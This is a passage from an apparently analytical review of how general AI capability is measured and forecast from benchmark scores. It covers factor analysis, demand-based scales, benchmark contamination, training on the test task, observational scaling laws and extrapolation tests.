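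Psychometricians' standard way to handle faulty anchors is to remove the questions that seem to work differently in the two groups, estimate ability again from the rest, and repeat. This relies on most anchors being sound. If eight of ten anchors became ten points easier for new models, the two unchanged ones would look faulty, and the procedure would remove them.

### Scales based on what tasks demand

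The ADeLe Team objects that the scale of Epoch's index depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data, and both change every few months. Epoch fixes the scores of two models, but that sets only the scale's zero point and unit. The team would avoid much of this problem by using a scale that isn't derived from models.

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", works in four steps:

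1. Experts define 18 capabilities, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences, and write a rubric that describes increasing levels of demand for each.
2. Annotators use the rubrics to give every task 18 ratings. A task might need a lot of scientific knowledge but little reasoning.
3. Researchers test a model on many rated tasks and plot its success rate against the level of demand on each scale. The result is a profile of 18 curves in place of one number.
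4. To predict whether the model will solve a new task, they compare the task's demands with what the model has managed before.

A task's rating stays the same when stronger models are released. An ability that all models share, or all lack, also stays on the scales, although factor analysis cannot detect it.

The team tested the predictions for 15 models, from early OpenAI models to o1. They used AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 on questions from tasks left out of the fitting. On the left-out tasks, scores ranged from 0.73 for a small Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o.

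The small drop from 0.82 to 0.80 is good evidence that demand ratings carry over to unfamiliar tasks. But these out-of-distribution tests used the same 15 models for fitting and checking, so they don't show whether the method can predict the scores of a model that nobody has tested yet. AUROC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would not reveal that a model did better than predicted on every task by the same amount in log-odds.

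Fixed ratings don't guarantee invariance either. Targeted training could make one familiar type of level-4 reasoning task as easy for new models as other tasks at level 3. Those tasks would still be rated 4, so success on them would overstate the models' general reasoning ability. With 18 scales, researchers would be more likely to notice where the discrepancy arose, provided they also tested reasoning with unfamiliar types of task.

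It's also uncertain how well people can judge a task's difficulty for AI from the task itself. Paquin and Jain used nine features of the text, such as the length of the chain of reasoning and the rarity of the words, to predict the difficulty of MMLU questions. These features explained under 4% of the variation, while a language model's encodings of the questions and answer options explained about 13%. ADeLe's rubrics require much richer judgements than those nine features, and its results show that the ratings help. The ADeLe team acknowledges that far more capable models and agents have appeared since it designed the first version in early 2025, and it has asked others to help develop new versions.

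## Have new training methods changed the factor?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, and other developers soon released their own. Reasoning models brought the sharpest change in training methods during the years that composites cover, so they are the best historical test of whether a factor persists after such a change.

If a new training method makes models more capable overall, scores rise on every benchmark by about as much as its difficulty and slope predict. The index then climbs faster, as it did after 2024, but its meaning stays the same. A method can also raise scores on some benchmarks by more than their difficulty and slope predict. An index value of 150 then reflects a different mix of skills than it used to, which is a failure of measurement invariance.

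There is only weak evidence that reasoning models have split the factor into more than one. There is better evidence that training for particular kinds of task changes scores on individual benchmarks, although the controlled experiments mostly use small open models.

### A factor that rose and fell

David Krakauer makes the case for a split in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, covering 2019 to 2025. Only 22 of the models had scores on all four of the benchmarks he used to compare periods. These were MMLU, GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Krakauer ran a separate principal component analysis for each of four periods:

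| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.42 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.41 |

(Krakauer's main table gives 1.24 and 1.88 for the first and last periods. Those values are too large, because four benchmarks have only four units of variance and the first component of the last period already takes 2.56 of them. The values here correct what looks like a scaling error, and for the middle periods they match the paper's appendix.)

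Krakauer thinks every skill improved together in the second period because all the laboratories used the same method, training larger models on more data, and that they later began to specialise. He interprets the second component of the last period as a split between "depth of search", which helps with MATH and GPQA, and "breadth of recall", which helps with MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. However, GPQA isn't one of the four benchmarks in the table, so we can't tell from the fall to 64% which side of the split it belongs on.

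### What four models can show

The last period has four models and four benchmarks. With four models, the correlation between two unrelated benchmarks is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1 (if scores are normally distributed). Some correlations will therefore be large by chance, which increases the first component's share of the variance. If the scores were random, that share would average about 60%, so a share of 64% is barely distinguishable from noise.

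Krakauer also ran a parallel analysis with 10,000 shuffled tables. The first component passed in all seven analyses, including those of the second and third periods, and the second component passed in none. The second came closest in a set of six benchmarks and nine models, with an eigenvalue of 1.49 against a threshold of 1.92. Krakauer could not run the test on the last period, and he says that period's two-factor structure is only a description of the data.

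Krakauer has more confidence in the earlier decline, between the second and third periods. With GPQA Diamond added to the set of benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. He argues that models within one period are too close in date for general progress to inflate the correlations between their scores, so the fall must reflect real divergence between laboratories.

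This argument fits the third period, which lasted six months, better than the second, which lasted thirteen. The second period begins with GPT-4, ends with Claude 3 Opus, and includes Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model in the five-benchmark data. Such a wide range of ability would raise the correlations. The samples are also so small that, for a single pair of benchmarks, the difference between a correlation of 0.90 in eight models and 0.73 in seven is less than one standard error.

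Even if the decline is real, reasoning models can't have caused it, because it came before them. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share of the four-benchmark variance peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and was still 93.3% with all the models included.

### Saturation can imitate a split

By the last period, scores on some of the benchmarks had little room left to rise. Krakauer counts a benchmark as saturated above 90%, and the curve he fitted to the best MMLU scores levels off at 94%. He acknowledges that saturation removes the variance that factor analysis needs. Saturation also lowers correlations, as does a narrower range of models, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

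Take two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.9, both on a standard scale. Scores on benchmark A predict 0.9² = 0.81 of the variance in benchmark B, and the other 0.19 is specific to B. Now suppose that the spread of scores on A shrinks to 30% of what it was, while the relationship between the two benchmarks stays the same. The variance that A predicts falls to 0.81 × 0.3² = 0.073, but the specific part is still 0.19. The new correlation is

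√(0.073 / (0.073 + 0.19)) = 0.53

If four benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + 3r) / 4. That share is 92.5% for a correlation of 0.9 and 65% for 0.53, close to the shares in Krakauer's second and fourth periods. For restricted range alone to lower all six correlations from 0.9 to 0.53, the models' spread in general capability would have to shrink to about 35% of its earlier size. A fall of this size therefore doesn't require a new dimension of ability, though this doesn't prove that restricted range caused it.

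### Did the factor rotate?

The share of variance is a poor guide to what a factor measures, because it can change while the loadings stay the same. Krakauer examines the loadings more directly in his rotation analysis. He treats the first component's weights, one per benchmark, as an arrow that turns if a new model changes the relative weights.

Adding a model never turned the factor's direction by more than 0.57 degrees on the four-benchmark battery, but adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees when the battery also included GPQA Diamond. Krakauer calls this "the great rotation" and suggests that general intelligence in AI now means something different, because models can leave procedural work to tools such as code interpreters.

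But 6.4 degrees is a small angle. If all five weights start at 0.45 and one benchmark accounts for the whole rotation, its weight falls to 0.35 and the others rise to 0.47. Because the first component is so dominant, models' scores on the old and new versions of the factor would correlate above 0.999.

The change in direction also depends on one model, DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model in the sense that o1 is. When Krakauer left out each model one at a time, removing DeepSeek V3 shifted the direction by 5.6 degrees. Removing GPT-4, which dates from early 2023, shifted it by 3.4 degrees, slightly more than the 3.2 degrees from removing the well-known reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Krakauer also notes that these benchmarks were meant for models without tools, which is a further problem for the explanation about tools.

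The stable result on four benchmarks also deserves some caution. Each step keeps all the older models, which limits how much a new model can change the weights. The weights also have to be nearly equal when all four benchmarks correlate strongly.

### Trade-offs beneath the factor

Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the first component's prediction from each score and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, and the average was −0.24. MATH and GPQA still correlated positively (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), while GSM8K and GPQA correlated negatively (−0.80). He interprets the negative values as trade-offs, in which models gain one skill but get worse at another.

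Most of the negative correlation comes from arithmetic. When the weights are nearly equal, removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With K benchmarks and remainders of similar size, the average correlation has to be about −1 / (K − 1), which is −0.25 for five. Krakauer's −0.24 would appear even if improving one skill never weakened another.

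When Krakauer removes only the trend over time, MATH and GPQA are also strongly correlated (0.86), as are GSM8K and HumanEval (0.90). The lowest correlation is 0.47, between GSM8K and GPQA. There may well be a mild distinction between harder reasoning and routine execution, but it doesn't look like a trade-off, since even the lowest correlation is positive.

### Why a later study found one factor

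Krakauer's 64% contrasts with the single dominant factor that Zhu found in July 2026 across 96 configurations of recent models. The simplest explanation is that Krakauer's figure was low because it came from four models and partly saturated tests, and that the factor was already present but took a larger sample and harder benchmarks to detect.

The split could also have been real but temporary. In late 2024, only some leading models reasoned at length. Once nearly all developers had adopted the method, it would mostly have stopped distinguishing their models and had little effect on the correlations between scores. Each study would then be right about the period it covered, and a composite would have been least reliable during the changeover, when forecasters most needed it.

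To tell these explanations apart, testers could run reasoning and non-reasoning models of similar strength on the same unsaturated benchmarks. DeepSeek V3 and R1 would be a good pair to include because DeepSeek built both on the same base model and the weights are public.

That comparison should include average scores as well as correlations, because a benchmark can become easier for all new models without changing the correlations. Finding such shifts requires experiments on the models.

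### Practice on the test task

The best-known experiment of this kind predates reasoning models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer base models the same extra training, and the newer models' lead almost disappeared. They call the practice behind that lead "training on the test task". The term covers methods such as adding instruction data to a model's initial training, or choosing training data by checking which mixture gives better benchmark scores, but not training on leaked test questions. They used November 2023 to separate older models from newer ones because technical reports began to describe such practices around then.

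To measure the lead, they fitted this equation to the models' scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

C is the computation used in training, c is the point where scores start to rise above the guessing rate r, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The quantity of interest is θ, the newer models' lead at equal computation.

The extra training used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models gained far more from it than the newer ones, and some that had scored at the guessing rate made double-digit improvements. After the extra training, the Qwen 1.5 models no longer appeared better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and the progress since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computation was about a sixth as large.

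The newer models' lead on MMLU, which is supposed to test knowledge, depended mostly on the question format. When the researchers stopped listing the answer options and instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability, the lead fell from 7 points to less than 1, so the newer models did not clearly know more than the older ones.

This changes what the score measures, and the effect on the index can be large. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a lead of 19 percentage points like the one on GSM8K (say, 59% against 40%) is equivalent to almost 8 index points.

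### Equal practice for reasoning models

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the same idea to reasoning. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5-Math family with versions that researchers had trained further to reason, and gave all of them practice in two steps:

1. The model learns the task's format by reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer.
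2. It answers the benchmark's questions repeatedly and receives a reward when an answer agrees with its own most common answer. This step doesn't use the answer key.

Before the extra training, the reasoning versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than their base model. Afterwards the gap nearly vanished, except for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a much stronger model's output. Memorising the test questions doesn't seem to explain the smaller gap, because models trained on half of one benchmark did about equally well on the other half.

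Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity. However, the practice they gave the models was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that produced several of the reasoning versions, so the base models may have caught up by learning to reason better. The experiment shows that a modest amount of extra training can close a large gap on mathematics benchmarks. To find out whether the factor still measures the same thing, someone would have to check whether this training also raised scores in unrelated subjects by as much as the index implies.

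Uneven preparation across models could also produce a split like Krakauer's. When Zhang and colleagues gave their models equal preparation, the second component's share of the variance fell from 13% to 7%. Their experiment didn't specifically concern reasoning models, but if some developers in late 2024 trained heavily on mathematics and others did not, part of any second dimension would reflect that difference.

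### Training data chosen to match benchmarks

Developers can now target benchmarks systematically by selecting training data that resembles them, even if the data contains no test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples. It then trains a classifier to predict those scores and uses the classifier to filter the whole document collection.

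Such filtering might improve general ability too, since text that resembles good exam questions may simply be good text. If the composite includes the same benchmarks used for filtering, a higher score could reflect either a general gain or a narrower one. Testing models on benchmarks that the developer did not target would help to show which it is.

### Contamination that looks like learning

Developers usually look for leaked test questions by searching their training data for matching strings of text, which misses reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that share a test question's content but not its wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the programming-contest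 problems they checked. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

They then trained models on reworded questions from half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the models had not seen. When the reworded questions were mixed in at a realistic rate, about 4 per 10,000 training items, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve.

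This is close to the worst case for an index, because the benchmark becomes easier for newer models and even secret questions of the same type would not reveal the problem, since the models do better on those too. The size of the effect in real models is less certain. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so the 10 to 11 points come from applying a rate estimated elsewhere to questions they had reworded themselves. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored barely above chance, which makes it a weak test of whether the skill transferred.

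Leading models show direct evidence of exposure to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and judged 59.4% of them faulty, many because the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention.

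These two defects reinforce each other. About 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, so a model with no prior exposure would probably not score much above 84%. Above that level, a higher score may mostly reflect memorization of the missing details. In one case, GPT-5.2 used recalled information from a software project's release notes to work out a parameter that the tests required. What the benchmark measures therefore changes most at the top of the scale, where forecasters look for the newest models.

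OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that scores 80% must therefore be passing some broken tasks. It may not have been exposed to them before, because some of the tests are too lax. Coding ability surely improved over those eight months, but we can't tell exactly how much from the benchmark.

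### Rankings and trends

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models can reproduce complete questions and reference answers from test sets across 20 benchmarks. Giving the models no credit for those questions lowers some scores substantially and changes the ranking. This correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. Still, the result seems to conflict with Xiao and Cheng's finding that contamination rarely reorders models, and it suggests that leakage now varies more between models.

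The trend can be wrong even where rankings hold. Zhu gives the example of a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it shifted the index by a factor of about 1.6 per year (0.49 on a logarithmic scale). Over three years, that would put a forecast off by a factor of more than four.

Exposure may affect a benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a question separates strong from weak models less well once it has circulated, and that easy questions are more likely to circulate than hard ones written by specialists. If so, most of the remaining information would come from the hardest questions, which have the fewest useful scores.

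One possible remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game between developers and proves that, under mild conditions, this rule has a single stable outcome, in which models rank by their underlying quality. To measure a trend as well as a ranking, testers would have to use the same practice for old and new models, year after year. They would also need permission to train the models, which some commercial developers don't readily give.

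## Can a factor fitted on weaker models predict stronger ones?

Researchers test extrapolation on existing models by fitting a factor to the weaker ones and predicting the scores of the stronger ones. These predictions have often been good when the stronger models had already been tested on other benchmarks, but they have been poor when the weaker models' scores gave little information about the range in which the stronger ones perform.

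### Observational scaling laws

Researchers usually forecast a larger model's performance by training smaller versions, plotting their errors against the computation used, and extending the line. Each family of models needs its own line, because families get different results from the same computation. BLOOM, for example, took about 3.9 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and scores 31% on MMLU. Qwen1.5-14B took slightly fewer, 3.4 × 10²³, and scores 69%. Most open families also come in only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable line.

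Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to pool the families. They assume that all models share a few underlying capabilities and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into those capabilities. Written for accuracy, their three equations are

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

B_{i,m} ≈ γ_i · S_m

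logit(Y_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

S_m is a short list of capability values for model m, and C_m is its training computation. B_{i,m} is its score on standard benchmark i, and Y_m is its score on the task to be predicted. θ_f sets how fast capability rises with computation, and ν_f sets where it starts. Only these two parameters depend on the model family f. Two models with the same S_m should therefore do equally well on the target task even if they come from different families, which amounts to assuming measurement invariance.

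To estimate S_m, Ruan and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 77 base models, from 21 families, on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpret these three as general capability, reasoning and programming. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). The smaller components were less closely related to compute.

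A prediction takes four steps:

1. Run the component analysis on the weaker models only.
2. Fit an S-curve that links their components to their scores on the target task.
3. Calculate a stronger model's components from its own scores on the standard benchmarks, with the weights from step 1.
4. Read its predicted score off the curve.

Step 3 lets the method work for models such as GPT-4, whose developers don't disclose how much computation they used. But it also requires that the stronger model already exist and have scores on the standard benchmarks, so these experiments test only the second link in a forecast, from the factor to a particular score.

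For example, the formula for two-digit multiplication weights each benchmark score, adds the results and subtracts 8. For Llama-2 7B the total is −0.27, which the S-curve converts to a score of 43%. For Llama-2 70B the total is 2.01, which converts to 88%.

### The held-out tests

In the standard version of the test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on the 47 models that took no more computation to train than Llama-2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because scores seemed to jump at a certain scale, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Too many of the 47 weaker models were already near perfect at arithmetic, so for arithmetic tasks the researchers lowered the cutoff to a quarter of Llama-2 7B's training computation.

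The curves predicted where scores would start rising sharply, even when most of the models used to fit them scored barely better than guessing. Predictions from computation or model size alone were much worse. One of the additional tasks, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, did not follow its predicted curve closely. The researchers suspect that their eight benchmarks didn't cover this skill.

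They also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agentic tasks. They held out the top 10% of models by agent score, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, although the held-out models were more than 10% ahead of the models used in the fit. This was impressive in 2024, when many people doubted that question-and-answer benchmarks had much to do with performance on agentic tasks. But the data included fewer than 30 models, so 10% was three at most. When they held out 20% on AgentBench instead, the curve somewhat underestimated the stronger models' scores.

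Ruan and colleagues also tested predictions about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. They used results from weaker models to predict, fairly accurately, how much the technique would improve stronger models' scores on school mathematics.

The researchers used three components partly because three gave the best predictions of the held-out results in most of these experiments, so the tests were not completely blind.

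### Predictions registered in advance

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on later models. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, the most capable open model at the time. The formulas for the "emergent" tasks predicted the new models' scores accurately. The formula for school mathematics without chain-of-thought prompting was slightly off, but still more accurate than a formula based on training compute.

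This is stronger evidence than any of the held-out tests, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet. But it covers only a short period. All 20 models were base models, so the check did not test the agent formulas. It also ended in the month that OpenAI released o1-preview, so it can't show whether the formulas would have held for reasoning models.

The formulas have two weaknesses. The first is that their predictions have a ceiling. The components are weighted sums of percentages, so they stop rising once a model scores 100% on every standard benchmark. With perfect scores, the registered formula for AgentBoard predicts a success rate of only about 59%, and an even better model could not get a higher prediction. GPT-4 already scored 96% on one of the seven inputs and 95% on another, so the formula was near its limit when it was registered. Epoch's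 index avoids this limit because its capability values have no maximum.

The other weakness is that the weights don't always match the skills a task needs. For three-digit subtraction, by far the largest weight is on XWinograd, a multilingual language test. One extra percentage point on XWinograd raises a predicted subtraction score of 50% to about 58%. Knowing several languages surely doesn't help with subtraction that much. XWinograd scores probably tracked something else that the better models had in common, so the formula would fail if a developer improved multilingual ability separately.

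### Predicting a hidden subtask

Kearns ran a similar test on the 4,395 open models from his factor analysis. He hid the 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks one at a time and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. Then he fitted the relationship between those capabilities and scores on the hidden subtask, using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. He compared the predictions from his factors with those from principal components, as in observational scaling laws, and from model size alone.

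| Predictor | Mean squared error, bottom 80% | Top 20% | Top 20%, without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns's factors | 0.860 | 1.156 | 0.894 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 | 0.995 |
| Size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 | 2.354 |

(The errors are on a transformed scale, so they don't translate directly into percentage points.)

Size was the worst predictor on all 19 subtasks. Scores on other tests therefore contain information about a strong model that its size doesn't.

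The comparison between factors and components is much less clear. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from one subtask, Temporal sequences. His test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both come from the same 19 subtasks. Pairing the errors by subtask makes the test more sensitive and gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still far from convincing. This experiment doesn't show that separating shared variance from noise improves predictions, although there are good theoretical reasons to separate them.

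The errors also varied greatly between subtasks. With Kearns's factors, the error was smaller for the top 20% of models than for the bottom 80% on 13 of the 19 subtasks. But the transformation magnifies noise near the guessing level, where many weak models are, so this doesn't mean that strong models are easier to predict. The predictions failed badly on a few subtasks, including Temporal sequences, with an error of 5.9, and Web of lies, with 4.8. The error on Logical deduction was 0.1.

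A likely reason for the failure on Temporal sequences is that the task depends on the capability that appears mostly in the largest models, so nearly all the models in the fit may have been guessing. Forecasters have the same problem with new, very hard benchmarks.

Kearns's test was easier than a real forecast because the capabilities were estimated from all the models, including the strongest, so only their link to the hidden subtask had to be extrapolated. But splitting the models by their scores on that subtask made the test harder. Models that happened to do well landed in the test group, and models that happened to do badly stayed in the fit. Even if the link were perfectly stable, a curve fitted this way would tend to be too flat and underestimate the top group. Ruan and colleagues' agent tests have the same problem because they also split models by the score being predicted, but their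 tests with a computation cutoff do not.

### When methods learn from weaker models

Research on cheaper testing shows a more drastic failure. Running a full benchmark can be expensive, so researchers try to estimate a model's full score from a small selection of questions. They use earlier models' results to choose the questions and to learn how the answers relate to the full score.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) compared several such methods on seven benchmarks from an open leaderboard. Each method could learn from 30 models and estimated a model's full score from 10% of the questions. In the ordinary test, the 30 models covered the whole range of ability. In the extrapolation tests, they came from the bottom 70% or the bottom 50% of models, and the methods estimated the scores of the top 30%.

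The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Full range | Fitted on bottom 70% | Fitted on bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ (informative questions, then a regression) | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Search++ (best of 10,000 random selections, then a regression) | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| AnchorPoints (weighted average of representative questions) | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| gp-IRT (item response theory and a weighted average) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
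| Plain average of random questions | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AIPW (random questions with a correction) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

mRMR++, the best method in the ordinary test, had almost six times the error when it was fitted only on the bottom half of models. It then put about 24% of pairs of strong models in the wrong order, compared with about 8% of pairs in the ordinary test. A plain average of randomly chosen questions did better than every method except AIPW.

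This happens because mRMR++ tends to select questions of medium difficulty for the models it was fitted on. A much stronger model may answer nearly all of them correctly, and then they can't show how strong it is. The regression adds to the error because it was fitted without any model that scored so high, and its estimate tends to fall back toward the scores in its training data. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their own method on models far outside the range it was fitted on. The older study *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* found the same weakness in the 11 methods it examined.

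The gp-IRT method, which uses item response theory, did noticeably better. Its error rose from 2.4 to 4.3 points, a far smaller increase than the regressions had. This is mildly encouraging for composites like Epoch's, which use the same kind of curve, though gp-IRT also uses a weighted average that may have helped.

### Why the corrected estimate held up

AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, uses the weaker models in a more cautious way. The tester runs the new model on a random sample of n questions out of N. A regression then learns to predict the new model's answer to a question from the weaker models' answers to it, and estimates how the new model would do on the rest. The final estimate is

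score on the sample + (N − n)/N × (average prediction for the rest − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose the new model gets 80% on a sample of 100 questions out of 1,000. The regression predicts an average of 80% for the sample and 76% for the other 900, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. The estimated score on all 1,000 questions is 80 + 0.9 × (76 − 80), or 76.4%.

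If the regression's predictions had been six points too low on every question, they would have averaged 74% and 70%. The difference would still be four points, and the estimate would still be 76.4%. The estimate is based on the new model's own answers, and the weaker models are used only to adjust for whether the sample is easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark. If the weaker models were no help, the estimate would be the new model's plain average on the sample.

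The improvement over that plain average was small, and the 95% intervals of the two methods overlap on all four measures that Bowyer and colleagues report. AIPW extrapolates safely, but in the ordinary test, where extrapolation wasn't needed, it was clearly less accurate than mRMR++ because it made less use of what the 30 models had in common.

Someone evaluating a new model should run at least a random sample of the benchmark's questions rather than rely entirely on a relationship fitted to weaker models. A forecaster can't do this for a model due in two years, because nobody can collect its answers yet.

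### From earlier models to later ones

None of these strength tests shows whether the relationship between computation and scores lasts. In *Prescriptive Scaling*, Zhang and colleagues tested that by splitting models according to date. The curve they fitted, an upper limit on scores at a given amount of pre-training computation, has the form

q(z) = y₀ + L σ(a + βz)

Here z is the logarithm of computation, y₀ is the lowest value of the limit, and L is how far the limit can rise above y₀. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so that about 2% of models exceed the curve.

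The researchers divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first covering mid-2024 and earlier and the last covering the first quarter of 2025. They fitted the curves on each of the first three periods and checked each fit on the period that followed.

The limits held on four of the six benchmarks but not on mathematics or instruction-following. Even where they held, up to 4% of the newer models could lie above them, twice the share that the curves predict. Accounting for computation clearly helped, though not hugely. Across all six benchmarks, the average error in the predicted share was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat limit that ignored computation.

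Zhang and colleagues then ran about 2,400 models that were missing from the leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best new scores were still below the old limits. Mathematics was again the main exception, and its limit had risen mostly for models with a lot of computation.

The leaderboard's scoring method may explain part of this stability. According to Kearns, the leaderboard scores BIG-Bench Hard by checking which answer option a model assigns the highest probability, so a reasoning model cannot work through the problem first. The other three stable benchmarks are also multiple-choice, whereas the mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks require a written answer. If the leaderboard scores all four multiple-choice benchmarks this way, the stable limits would reflect what models can answer immediately, and the gains from reasoning would appear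 mainly in mathematics.

The limit also looks much less stable if we hold model size constant instead of computation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on difficult mathematics between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, one of the stable benchmarks, it rose from 15% to 52%. One reason is that developers now train small models on far more text. Llama-2 7B learned from 2 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and Llama-3 8B from 15 trillion, according to data from Ruan and colleagues. A forecaster who measured scale by parameter count would have seen a large shift on MMLU-Pro, while one who used computation would have seen little.

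When Zhang and colleagues ran a component analysis on their benchmarks, the first three components explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first clearly rose with computation. The amount of computation used for a model may therefore help predict its general capability but be of very little help in predicting its particular strengths.

They also checked whether the link between two mathematics benchmarks had changed. Using 90 models, they predicted scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from scores on an older test, MATH-500. Models released after the competition did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). This suggests the link was reasonably stable, at least for two tests with such similar content.

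### Strength, date and family

These studies all test models outside the group used for fitting, but they change different things:

| Test | Fitted on | Checked on | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, main test | 47 models with less computation | 30 models with more | Strength |
| Ruan and colleagues, registered formulas | Models available by May 2024 | 20 models released by September 2024 | Date, with some stronger models and new families |
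| Kearns | Lowest 80% on the hidden subtask | Top 20% | Strength |
| Bowyer and colleagues, extrapolation | Models from the bottom 50% or 70% | Top 30% | Strength |
| Bowyer and colleagues, new family | Models from other families | One family left out | Family |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models from one period | Models from the next, within the same range of computation | Date |

Success on one kind of split is weak evidence of success on others. Bowyer and colleagues repeated their comparison with a whole model family, such as Qwen or Llama, left out of the fit. The error of mRMR++ was 1.92 points, compared with 1.90 when the family was included. That result alone would have made the method look very robust, even though its error could rise to 11 points for stronger models.

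The date test has the opposite gap, because Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only within the range of computation that the earlier models had covered. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of time, but the next leading model will probably be both newer and beyond that range. A curve that stays the same over time within the range may still have the wrong shape outside it.

The registered formulas of Ruan and colleagues come closest to a real forecast because the new models differed in date from those used to fit the formulas, and some also differed in strength and family. The ADeLe tests changed the tasks but used the same models.

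A better design would fit a factor on weaker models from an early period, then test it separately on stronger models from that period, equally weak models from a later period, and models that are both later and stronger. Errors only in the later, stronger group would show that strength and date cause errors in combination, which testing each separately can't detect. Leaving out one model family at a time would add a comparison across families. This design would need many models at every level of strength in both periods, all tested in the same way. Open leaderboards can supply enough small models, but there are far fewer models at the top of the scale.

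## How well have forecasts of future scores turned out?

Straight-line forecasts of the index have so far been too low, usually by a few months' worth of progress and by more when reasoning models arrived. Among forecasts of scores on particular benchmarks, some have been too high and others too low. Forecasting scores for a given date is a harder test than predicting the scores of existing models, because the forecaster also has to predict how capable the best model will be on that date.

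### The trend and the latest scores

The 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured is about 13 points a year on the public index (95% interval: 10.7 to 16.0). In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record since September 2024 and got 14 points a year.

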